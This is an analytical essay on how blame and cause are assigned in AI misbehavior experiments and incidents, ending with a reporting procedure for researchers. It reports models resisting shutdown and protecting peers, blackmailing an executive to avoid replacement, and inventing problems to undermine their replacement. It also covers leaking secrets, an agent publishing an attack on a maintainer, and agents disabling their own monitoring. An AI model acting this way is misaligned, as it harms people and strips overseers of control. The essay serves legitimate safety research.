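The replication confirmed that models protect good peers more, but its rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the published ones by more than 20 percentage points. The original researchers also got different results when they reran that model with the same set-up, possibly because Google had updated it. More reasoning effort increased the protective behavior in Gemini 3 Flash and reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5.

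Self-preservation may still play some part. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 1% of trials without a peer and an average of 31% with one. Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that if it shut down, its peer would "lose its partner". The threat to the model was the same with and without a peer, so it can't explain the difference in Gemini 3 Pro's rates, though it may have been necessary for the behavior in both cases.

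Confusion about the instructions seems a less likely explanation here than in the math experiment. In 99% of the transcripts in which Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, an AI judge found that the model had noticed the conflict with its instructions and given a reason for going ahead. But the model may still not have known which side of the conflict should take priority. The replication did not test the closest equivalent of Google DeepMind's change, which would be to state that accurate grading takes priority over the other agent's survival. If the model then stopped protecting the other agent, the lack of that statement would be one cause of the protection. If it continued, the instructions would be a much weaker explanation than they were for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

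## How does the choice of background shift blame between model and experimenter?

The same transcripts and blackmail rates can lead us to blame either the model or the experimenters, depending on what we treat as normal. If we treat the blackmail scenario as normal working life, we single out the model's threatening email as the cause and blame the model. But if we compare the scenario with ordinary use of AI, the scenario itself is unusual, so we see it as the cause and blame the people who wrote it.

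### Three questions in one sentence

"Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an executive because he planned to shut it down" can answer three different questions.

| Question | What would help to answer it |
|---|---|
| What made the difference? | Runs with and without the shutdown notice |
| What is the model disposed to do? | Its behavior across many situations, including ones nobody designed to provoke it |
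| Who is answerable for the blackmail? | What each party knew, could control and owed to others |

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. A wine glass is fragile even while it stands in a cupboard. If someone breaks it with a hammer, it can all be true that the blow made the difference, that the glass was disposed to break, and that the person is responsible. But an extreme test reveals little about a disposition, since a hammer also breaks things that nobody would call fragile.

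Dray notes that "was responsible for" sometimes means only "was the cause of" and sometimes means "was to blame for". Law and morals also need a meaning in between, "was answerable for", because we have to know what a person answers for before we can praise or blame them for it. Hart and Honoré held that saying someone caused a harm gives a reason to hold that person responsible, but not a sufficient one. An ablation can therefore contribute to a judgment about blame without settling it.

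### The case against the model

Companies replace software all the time, and office email often contains secrets. An assistant who learned on the same day that he was losing his job and that his boss was having an affair would not normally blackmail him. Judged against ordinary office life, the most abnormal thing in the scenario is the model's blackmail email. Anthropic compares such a model to a trusted coworker who suddenly starts working against the company. In *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*, the law professor Salib (2025) argues that situations with similarly limited options are common in the real world, for instance when companies switch to a newer model.

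Hart and Honoré's choice principle strengthens the case for blaming the model, because a deliberate act can displace earlier causes. Anthropic defines agentic misalignment as behavior in which models "independently and intentionally choose harmful actions", and the researchers never told a model to blackmail anyone. In the first demonstration, Claude Sonnet 3.6 listed the advantages and drawbacks of five options, including accepting the shutdown and asking Kyle to discuss the situation, before it chose the threat. Salib quotes GPT-4.5's reasoning that the "best strategic move" was to use Kyle's personal situation as leverage, and says that any court would call this intent if a human extortionist had said it.

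The low blackmail rates of some models also shift blame toward the models that blackmailed more often. With the same threat and goal conflict, GPT-4o blackmailed in 15% of runs, Claude Haiku 3.5 in 10% and Qwen3-235B in 9%, so the scenario did not force every model to do it. Low rates don't prove better values, though, because a less capable model may miss the opportunity.

Salib calls the models' harmful acts purposeful "in the behaviorist sense", without claiming that models have real intentions or experiences. He does so mainly because the models behaved so differently in the control runs. That difference shows that they responded to the threat or the goal conflict, but not that they had a purpose. Someone who acts for a purpose usually stops when the act can no longer achieve it, and the experiments by Järviniemi and colleagues left open whether models do the same.

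### The case against the experimenter

In *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, the blogger thezvi quotes Aengus Lynch, one of the researchers behind the 2025 study. Lynch said the team went through hundreds of prompts to trigger blackmail in Claude. He said nobody had seen such blackmail in real use because AI agents at the time had limited permissions. They could read emails but not send them, or they needed human approval to act.

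If agents with limited permissions are the norm, the unrestricted email tool and the missing alternatives are abnormal. The experimenters deliberately put both into the scenario, so the abnormality principle and the choice principle both point to them. The model's email is then only what such a prompt produces.

A pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, made this case most forcefully and, according to thezvi, called the approach "deeply, offensively unserious work". The main objection was that the study did not clearly describe a real situation that would give a model similar inputs, or explain how the model's response would then do harm. Nostalgebraist argued that the blackmail story was too bizarre for anyone to tell what real situation it stood for, or whether the model's response would be wrong there. Another critic compared the study to a trolley problem, in which pulling a lever kills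 one person to save several others. On this view, the researchers had watched a model pull the lever and announced that AI can choose murder.

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, agreed that the scenarios were unrealistic but defended them as an existence proof. Anthropic had trained its models to be helpful, harmless and honest, and the study showed that they could still do something very harmful without being told to.

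Hubinger also accepted much of the critics' explanation that blackmail is a fitting way for a language model to continue a story full of clues pointing to it. He thought this explained the behavior without excusing it, because developers don't want models that blackmail people whenever a situation reads like fiction. He thought the behavior was hardest to defend in the version without a goal conflict, where the model had no higher aim than to keep itself running.

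A less scientific motive may also have shaped the scenario. In March 2026 the software developer Willison (2026) posted a remark by a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team, who said that the point was "to have something to describe to policymakers" that would make the risk vivid. Hubinger described the aim as finding failures that could help to improve training, and the researchers could have had both aims. The wish to impress policymakers makes them more responsible for how the public understood the results, but it doesn't affect whether the models were disposed to behave as they did.

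### One passage in the system prompt

Nostalgebraist then wrote three more realistic versions of the scenario. In these, the company was moving one product feature from Claude Opus 4 to OpenAI's o3, the employees behaved more professionally, and there was no goal conflict. One version also left out the affair. Nostalgebraist ran each version ten times and found one case of blackmail in 30 runs. But in about half the runs, the model tried to undermine the change, for instance by telling other employees about the affair or inventing technical problems. This surprised nostalgebraist, who found it more alarming than Anthropic's results.

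Nostalgebraist then took one version and deleted the passage in its system prompt that told the model to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. In ten runs without the passage, the model never reasoned about its survival or tried to stop the change. If half of all runs normally went wrong and the deletion had no effect, ten good runs in a row would happen about once in a thousand tries.

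Deleting the same passage from Anthropic's original scenario did not stop the blackmail, and Lynch also said that the behavior persisted without it. The passage was therefore a but-for condition of the resistance in nostalgebraist's version, but the rest of the original scenario was enough to produce the blackmail without it.

A model that turns against its employer after an ordinary instruction has a fault that its developer should fix, even if the instruction made the difference. The result from the realistic version seems to move blame toward the experimenters, because they wrote the passage, but the passage looks harmless and a company could easily write something similar. Thezvi expects people to give agents goals and access to critical systems more and more often.

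### Can a model's act be voluntary?

The case against the model depends on treating its act as a choice. Hart and Honoré's rule, which Summers quotes, concerns the "free deliberate and informed act or omission of a human being". Read literally, the rule excludes AI models, but Hart and Honoré were not writing about AI, so their wording doesn't settle whether we should extend it to models. We can still ask how far a model's act is deliberate, informed and free.

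The models' written reasoning is the best evidence that they acted deliberately. But Anthropic prompted them to deliberate, and Lynch and colleagues warn that written reasoning may not reflect what led to an action.

To act in an informed way, a model would have to understand that its email will harm someone. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far more often when it called the situation real, so in many runs it apparently didn't think it was writing fiction. In other runs it may have. A participant in the debate with Hubinger described a series of cases with no clear boundary between them:

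- A user describes Hrothgar, King of the Dwarves, and asks the model whether Hrothgar would blackmail the prince of the elves.
- The user asks the model to write Hrothgar's next line.
- The user tells the model, "You are Hrothgar."
- The user tells the model that it is Alex, an AI assistant at a company.

A model that answers yes to the question about Hrothgar has not blackmailed anyone. If it thinks Alex is a character too, its email is more like a line of dialogue than a threat. The model would then know less about what it was doing, but the act would be just as dangerous if the email account were real.

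Freedom is the hardest condition, because Anthropic's scenario contains everything that can make an act less than fully voluntary on Hart and Honoré's test: a threat, a duty from an assigned goal, and no harmless way out. Anyone who judges the model like a human employee therefore has several possible excuses to consider.

Whether these excuses succeed depends on value judgments. Dray illustrates this with the historian N. A. Graebner's account of the Mexican War of 1846. Graebner argued that the United States could have increased its pressure, moderated its demands or let things drift, whereas Mexico could only fight or capitulate. He considered capitulation unthinkable, so he concluded that Mexico had only one real choice and placed none of the war's cause on its side. Claude Opus 4 could blackmail Kyle or accept its replacement. Blackmail was its only real choice only if acceptance was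 unthinkable for an AI model. Hubinger thinks models should practically never act to preserve themselves, but Nostalgebraist was less sure that an ideal AI should be indifferent to its shutdown.

Anyone who wants to blame the model faces a tension. The less its survival matters, the weaker its excuse that it acted under threat. But people who think its survival doesn't matter at all often think so because they regard the model as a tool, and a tool can't act voluntarily. Those who see it as an agent with its own interests have more reason to take the excuse seriously.

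Models have fewer excuses in the espionage scenario, because they leaked the blueprints even when nothing threatened them. The only excuse left is that a model had a duty to pursue its assigned goal, but such a duty has limits. In Dray's example, a driver borrows a car and promises its owner to use the brakes only at major intersections, but the promise doesn't oblige him to run over a pedestrian in the middle of a block. An instruction to serve American interests is a similarly weak justification for leaking an employer's secrets.

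If a model's act is not voluntary, it doesn't displace earlier causes. We would then look past it to the humans who shaped the situation, including the experimenters and the developers who trained the model, just as people look past the weakened bracing of a collapsed roof. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about how AI systems behave, and found that such text contributes to misalignment. Much larger commercial models may respond differently, but if they don't, the choice of training text is one of the earlier causes, and the developer who chose the text is more answerable than the novelists and bloggers who wrote it.

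### Inducement and opportunity

Even if the model's act is voluntary, others may share responsibility for it. Hart and Honoré distinguished their central idea of a cause from two other kinds of cases, in which one person gives another either a reason or an opportunity to act.

Inducement typically involves using a bribe, a threat or persuasion to get another person to do something. That person may act freely, but whoever induced the act shares responsibility for it. Anthropic's researchers came close to inducement when they gave the model a reason to blackmail Kyle and revised their prompts to make harmful behavior more likely. But they never proposed blackmail to the model, and they wanted to observe it, not profit from it. They also harmed nobody, since Kyle is fictional. Their part in bringing about the blackmail is therefore little reason to condemn them.

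Hart and Honoré held that carelessly giving others an opportunity to do harm is a cause of that harm if people are known to exploit such opportunities, as thieves do with unlocked cars in New York. Before 2025, few companies had reason to expect an email assistant to use evidence of an affair for blackmail. Once Anthropic had published its results, a company that gave one of the worst-behaved models the same access, without requiring human approval, would have been more like the careless car owner. The models had not changed, but a careful company now had reason to expect this behavior. Giving the same access to a later Claude model that never blackmails in this test would be less careless, at least with respect to blackmail.

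Lipton argues that an opening can be a cause even if people rarely exploit it. If someone steals an unlocked car in an unusually safe neighborhood, the owner's neglect is still a cause if it made the theft significantly more likely. It would not be a cause if the thief would almost certainly have found another way to do the same harm. By this test, the affair was a cause of the blackmail in Anthropic's scenario, but it may not have been a cause of Claude Opus 4's resistance in general, since the model found several other ways to resist in nostalgebraist's versions.

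### What a contrived scenario shows about a model

Blaming the experimenters doesn't remove the disposition their experiment revealed. If a company releases the model afterward, customers get those same tendencies. Hubinger is therefore right that an unrealistic scenario can reveal a real fault.

How often the fault will do harm is a different matter, because that also depends on how often similar situations arise:

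expected cases = number of sessions × share of sessions with such a situation × rate of harm in that situation

Suppose people use a model in 100 million sessions, and it resorts to blackmail in 96% of the sessions that resemble the scenario. If one session in ten million resembles it, we should expect about ten cases of blackmail, and if one in ten thousand does, about 9,600. These shares are invented, because the experiment estimates only the rate of blackmail within the scenario, and that rate may differ in real use. In 2025 Anthropic knew of no such behavior in real deployments and thought its exact scenarios were unlikely to occur.

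The experiment also leaves open what kind of disposition it revealed. Järviniemi and colleagues give two explanations for a model that resists shutdown in a scenario designed to make it resist. The model may have a general tendency to preserve itself, or it may lack adversarial robustness, so that a carefully designed text could manipulate it into almost any behavior. Either would be a fault in the model. But if the model is just easy to manipulate, the danger comes mostly from strange or hostile inputs, while a tendency to preserve itself could show up wherever something threatens it.

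Thezvi gives a lot of weight to Lynch's report that prompts written for Claude also worked on other companies' models without changes. This makes a quirk of Claude an unlikely explanation. But it doesn't rule out a lack of robustness, because models trained on similar text could all be vulnerable to the same story.

### "Misaligned" or "unsanctioned"?

Järviniemi and colleagues avoid the term "misaligned behaviour" because it suggests that a model's behaviour stems from values that differ from people's. They consider this a prominent explanation, but think their observations often allow others. They instead use "unsanctioned" for actions a model takes on its own that violate norms or human intentions, which describes the act without explaining it. The term "agentic misalignment" includes an explanation, and Anthropic's word "intentionally" makes that explanation easier to read as an accusation.

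The term "unsanctioned" is also flawed because it doesn't specify whose approval was missing. A model may answer to its developer, the company that wrote its system prompt and the user, who may want different things. In a simulation by Lynch and colleagues, GPT-5.5 works on the laptop of Marcus, a founder who is closing his company. Marcus asks it to delete the record of a $35,000 payment to himself from a list of the company's assets, and it does so with his approval but without his investors' approval.

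Lynch and colleagues call this harmful compliance, and reserve "agentic misalignment" for cases in which a model pursues its own motivation against a user's instructions. They describe Marcus as plainly the harmful actor, but they also fault GPT-5.5 for failing to stop. By then, it had seen an investor question the figures and had read a lawyer's instruction to wait for her approval before sending them out.

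### The agent that attacked a software maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Willison (2026) describes the change as a minor potential performance improvement. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, rejected it, and the agent published an article of about 1,100 words attacking him. Lynch and colleagues call the incident a real-world warning sign.

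According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the agent's operator came forward anonymously mid-month and described the project as a "social experiment". If so, the operator was also an experimenter, but the experiment involved real people who had not agreed to take part.

*An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) includes the operator's statement and the file that defined the agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it to have strong opinions, not to stand down when it was right, and not to be an asshole. It contained no instruction to attack anyone.

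The combative lines fit the article well, but nobody has tested the same agent with the standard file after the same rejection, so we can't tell how much they mattered. It is also unclear who wrote them. The standard file includes an invitation for the agent to edit it, and the operator did not know when the line about not standing down had appeared. If the agent added that line, the file was partly a product of the agent's earlier behavior, and the operator contributed by letting it rewrite its own instructions.

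The operator's part is clearer. The operator had told the agent to blog frequently, and usually answered its reports of comments with something like "you respond, dont ask me". By the operator's account, nobody reviewed the article before the agent posted it. A review would very probably have stopped it, regardless of which model wrote it or what the file said. The agent then ran for another six days. Under Hart and Honoré's rule, read literally, the agent's act can't displace the operator's carelessness as a cause, because the agent is not human. One reader of Shambaugh's post compared the operator to someone who leaves a gun where a monkey can find it.

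The model's role is the least certain. The operator switched between several models from different providers so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. We don't know which model wrote the article, so we can't check whether another model would have behaved better or say how responsible its developer is.

Shambaugh's rejection was also a but-for condition of the attack. In the agent's history, it is the obvious difference between the day of the attack and the days without one. Yet blaming him would be absurd, because turning down code is a normal part of a maintainer's work.

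All this assumes that the agent acted on its own, which Shambaugh considers 75% likely. He gives a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the article, and 5% that a person wrote it while pretending to be an AI. If the operator ordered it, the agent's behavior was harmful compliance and reveals much less about what agents do unprompted. The operator would be responsible whether the agent acted alone or on orders, so the odds matter more for understanding the agent than for assigning blame.

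*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) describes two incidents in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. OpenAI said in October 2026 that this might be "benign" over-persistence, though it did not yet have a satisfying explanation. Even if the agents meant no harm, OpenAI would still be answerable for giving them the power to switch off their own monitoring.

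## How should a report state a cause together with its background?

Researchers can name a single cause without misleading readers if they also say which cases they compared and what those cases had in common. They can work out both before running any experiments, and a reviewer can check a finished paper for both.

### A procedure for researchers and reviewers

1. List every condition that the behavior depended on or may have depended on. Go through the system prompt, the documents the model reads, the tools, the model version, the sampling settings and the scoring. Include absences that someone could easily fill, such as a missing prohibition or a missing human reviewer.
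2. Mark each condition as a candidate cause, part of the field, or unexamined. A candidate cause differs between the runs under comparison. A condition is part of the field if all the runs share it and the claim covers only cases that share it too. It is unexamined if nobody recorded it, or if the claim also covers cases in which it would be different.
3. Check that no condition has two marks. If only one sentence of the system prompt varies, list that sentence separately from the rest.
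4. Say what the field represents (one model, one scenario or a kind of deployment) and why it is a sensible choice.
5. Vary at least one setting from each class of background: the system prompt, tool access, the model version and the sampling settings.
6. State the cause relative to the field, with the rates.
7. Put any claim about blame in a separate sentence, with its own reasons.

How a condition should be marked depends on how broad a claim the researchers want to make. The name Alex in Anthropic's blackmail study is part of the field if the conclusion is about Alex, but it is unexamined if the conclusion is about email agents in general. Researchers can always turn an unexamined condition into part of the field by narrowing their claim.

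If a study makes two comparisons, the report should list the cause and background conditions separately for each. The model was part of the causal field when Anthropic varied the threat, but it was the candidate cause when Anthropic compared 16 models, so a single list for the whole study would include the model as both background and cause.

A causal field that represents a kind of deployment needs the most support. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, treat behavior as a function of the model, the prompts and tools around it, and the context of use. They imagine two medical assistants built on the same model. One answers a question about a drug interaction immediately, while the other has to ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies first. Testing the model alone can't reveal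 this difference.

They also compared three models under four system prompts. One prompt included an instruction to help users check the model's answers. It raised Claude Opus 4.7's average score for this behavior from 0.42 to 2.00, the maximum, but left GPT-4o's at 0.33. With only 12 requests per prompt and model, small differences mean little, but the difference between these two models is large. A researcher who tested only Claude would have credited the prompt with an effect it did not have on GPT-4o.

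Researchers should first vary the background settings most likely to differ where readers will apply the result. If changing a setting leaves the effect about the same, the causal field can include both values. If the effect changes, the report should count the setting among the causes or narrow the claim.

### A template and three rewrites

Three sentences are enough for most results:

> In FIELD, changing CAUSE from A to B changed the rate of BEHAVIOR from X to Y, with N runs of each. SHARED CONDITIONS stayed the same throughout. The effect of UNEXAMINED CONDITIONS is unknown.

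The second sentence needs only the shared conditions that readers are likely to overlook. The full list can go in an appendix.

The claim "a replacement threat causes blackmail" becomes:

> In the version of Anthropic's 2025 blackmail scenario without a goal conflict, changing the news from a promise not to replace Claude Opus 4 to a threat to replace it that day raised its blackmail rate from 0% to 86%, with 100 runs per condition. The evidence of an affair, the unrestricted email tool and the lack of harmless alternatives stayed the same. The effect of temperature is unknown.

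This version keeps readers from expecting the same behavior from GPT-4.1, which never blackmailed under the threat alone, or from an agent with no leverage over anyone. It also makes clear that the comparison was between a threat and a promise. All of these runs mentioned replacement, so the result does not show how the model behaves when nobody mentions it.

"Ambiguous instructions cause shutdown resistance" becomes:

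> In Google DeepMind's version of the math task, with problems left to solve, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to comply immediately in 16% of 1,000 runs when given a plain instruction to allow shutdown. Replacing that instruction with one that gave shutdown priority and told the model to keep running next_task cut the rate to 0%, also over 1,000 runs. The task and the shutdown notice stayed the same. The effect of the priority rule without the next_task line is unknown.

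Readers of the short claim could infer that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown in 16% of runs, that stating the priority was enough to prevent it, or that Grok 4 would also obey. The rewrite supports none of these inferences.

The third claim, "a system prompt caused a chatbot's offensive posts", concerns a product rather than an experiment, so the template needs some changes:

> In July 2025, an update that added instructions to Grok led it to post antisemitic replies on X. The new instructions included one not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. The underlying language model stayed the same, while the posts Grok was answering changed. It is unknown how large the effect was or how the same instructions would affect another company's model.

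The short claim implies that the model played no part, whereas the rewrite means only that the model didn't change. Blame then goes in a separate sentence: xAI is answerable for the posts because it controlled the prompt, the model and the account. xAI would be answerable whether the prompt or the model contributed more, so "it was the prompt, not the model" doesn't excuse it. The distinction between prompt and model would matter much more for blame if one company had supplied the model and another had written the prompt.

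### What it costs to vary the background

Suppose researchers want to test two candidate causes (a threat and a goal conflict) along with four background settings, one from each class. If each of these six factors has two values, there are 2⁶ = 64 combinations. At 100 runs per combination, the test takes 6,400 runs, as many as a four-arm test of 16 models. Adding a third value for each background setting would raise the total to 324 combinations and 32,400 runs.

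Two other designs need fewer runs. Researchers can run the four combinations of threat and goal conflict against one standard background, then repeat them with one background setting changed at a time. That takes 20 combinations, or 2,000 runs. Alternatively, they can choose the value of every condition at random for each run, as Järviniemi and colleagues did, and stop once the estimates are precise enough.

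The table gives 95% margins of error in percentage points, calculated for rates near 50%, where chance has the most influence.

| Design | Runs | Average effect of the threat | Change in that effect when one background setting changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 64 combinations | 6,400 | ±2.5 | ±4.9 |
| One background change at a time | 2,000 | ±4.4 | ±13.9 |
| Random combinations | 640 | ±7.7 | ±15.5 |

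Random sampling is efficient because every run provides information about all six conditions. With 640 runs, about 320 include the threat and 320 don't, and the same is true of the goal conflict and each background setting. It is enough if the researchers want to know which conditions matter most on average.

It is less precise about any particular combination, since each gets only about ten runs. Suppose a model blackmails in half of the runs with one of the 64 combinations and never with the others. The average rate would be about 1.6% with the threat and 0% without it, so the threat would seem almost harmless. With 100 runs of every combination, the researchers would see about 50 cases of blackmail, all with that combination.

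When there are many conditions, random sampling may be the only option. Järviniemi and colleagues varied 12 factors, whose values allow about 7.4 million combinations, but averaged about 2,500 runs for each pair of model and environment. Their main formula also gives each factor a fixed multiplier, so it would not reveal a combination that is dangerous because of how its factors interact.

A reasonable compromise is to sample at random first and then test every combination of the few conditions that seem to matter. With three such conditions, the second stage takes eight combinations and 800 runs, for a total of 1,440. The researchers should base the final rates only on the new runs, because the first 640 include the lucky results that made a condition look important.

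None of these designs helps with a claim about a particular deployment unless the deployed combination was tested. A company that wants to know whether its own email agent is safe should use most of its runs to test that agent's actual prompt, tools and model version, and should vary the settings it may soon change.

### What existing guidance asks for

Most of the recent reporting guidance covers what a model can do rather than how it tends to behave. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of nine countries and the European Union), excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, as well as the interpretation of results. Still, much of the guidance would suit a scenario experiment.

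McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts to develop the most detailed standard, which is for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks authors to report ablations or say that they ran none, and adds that changing only the sampling usually doesn't count as an ablation. That is a good reason to vary the prompt and tools as well as the temperature.

For evaluations in general, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from the Canadian government department ISED, recommends describing the context of use and where the results may not generalize. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes that evaluators register their plans in advance and justify any departures from them.

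| Item | Who asks for it |
|---|---|
| Model version | McCaslin and colleagues; ISED |
| Prompts | McCaslin and colleagues; ISED; Vishwarupe and colleagues |
| Tools | McCaslin and colleagues; Vishwarupe and colleagues |
| Temperature | ISED; McCaslin and colleagues, for full credit |
| Ablation results, or a statement that there are none | McCaslin and colleagues |
| Whether prompts and tools stayed fixed or varied | Vishwarupe and colleagues |
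| Cases to which the claim applies | ISED; Vishwarupe and colleagues |
| Each revision of the test, the reason for it and its effect on the results | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science |

The last item would be especially useful for scenarios that researchers revised until a model misbehaved, because readers could see how hard the researchers had to search for the misbehavior.

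The template by Vishwarupe and colleagues comes closest to the procedure above. One of its six rows covers the combinations of model, prompts and context that the evidence supports, and the template allows "not measured" as an answer. But neither that template nor STREAM's checklist includes a step for checking that no condition is treated as both background and cause, or for separating causal claims from claims about blame. ISED does call for evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer, which matters for blame because a company that tests its own model has an interest in finding the cause elsewhere.

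In January 2026 the US standards agency NIST announced draft voluntary practices in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, quotes the draft's warning that an analysis may not account for "prompt format or task environmental conditions". The Princeton researchers want evaluators to vary such conditions deliberately and to run each task several times. They found that rewording a request without changing its meaning could make an agent fail. In the study by Järviniemi and colleagues, however, small changes in wording had almost no effect on misbehavior, so a condition that affects whether an agent succeeds at a task may not affect whether it misbehaves.

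Publishing every detail also has a drawback. ISED warns that public test material can end up in the training data of later models, which makes the test useless. Researchers could publish the list of conditions and their marks while keeping some versions of the scenario private.

### Would every claim become unreadable?

A causal claim can leave out its field if everyone assumes the same one. Mackie's example is "eating sweets causes tooth decay." The field is human beings who have some of their own teeth, but a speaker doesn't need to say so.

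Readers of AI research have no such shared assumption. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined academic papers that test language models and estimated that 52.5% of their abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about specific models. Only 21.2% of the full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on or off. The paper describes an imaginary study whose abstract says that language models fail at clinical diagnosis but omits the nine-word qualifier "GPT-4o mini, reasoning off, no tools, no web search".

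A headline has less room, but "Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an executive in a test after a replacement threat" still names the model and shows that this was a test. The three-sentence version can go in the abstract or the results.

### Can a list of conditions ever be complete?

No list will include everything a blackmail email depended on, but on Mackie's account we can know a cause without naming all the conditions that accompanied it. One of his examples is a piece of blue litmus paper that turns red when someone dips it in a liquid. The observer can conclude that the dipping caused the change by looking for any other relevant difference between the paper before and after and finding none, without a complete list of possible causes beforehand. The conclusion could still be wrong, because the observer may have missed a difference. Considering fewer possible causes makes it easier to be sure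 that nothing else changed, but also makes it more likely that the real cause is left out.

Scenario experiments have an advantage here because researchers can compare two prompts word by word and list every difference between them, even though they can't list everything the two runs share. The main remaining risk is a change outside the text, such as an unannounced update to a model that runs on its developer's servers. Researchers can make such an update unlikely to affect only one prompt by running both prompts in random order over the same days, instead of finishing one before starting the other.

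The comparison does not test the conditions that the runs share, so an incomplete list of them does little to weaken the claim that the threat made a difference in these runs. But it does limit how far anyone can extend that claim. The "unexamined" entries that matter most are therefore the ones likely to change in real use, such as whether a person approves the agent's emails.
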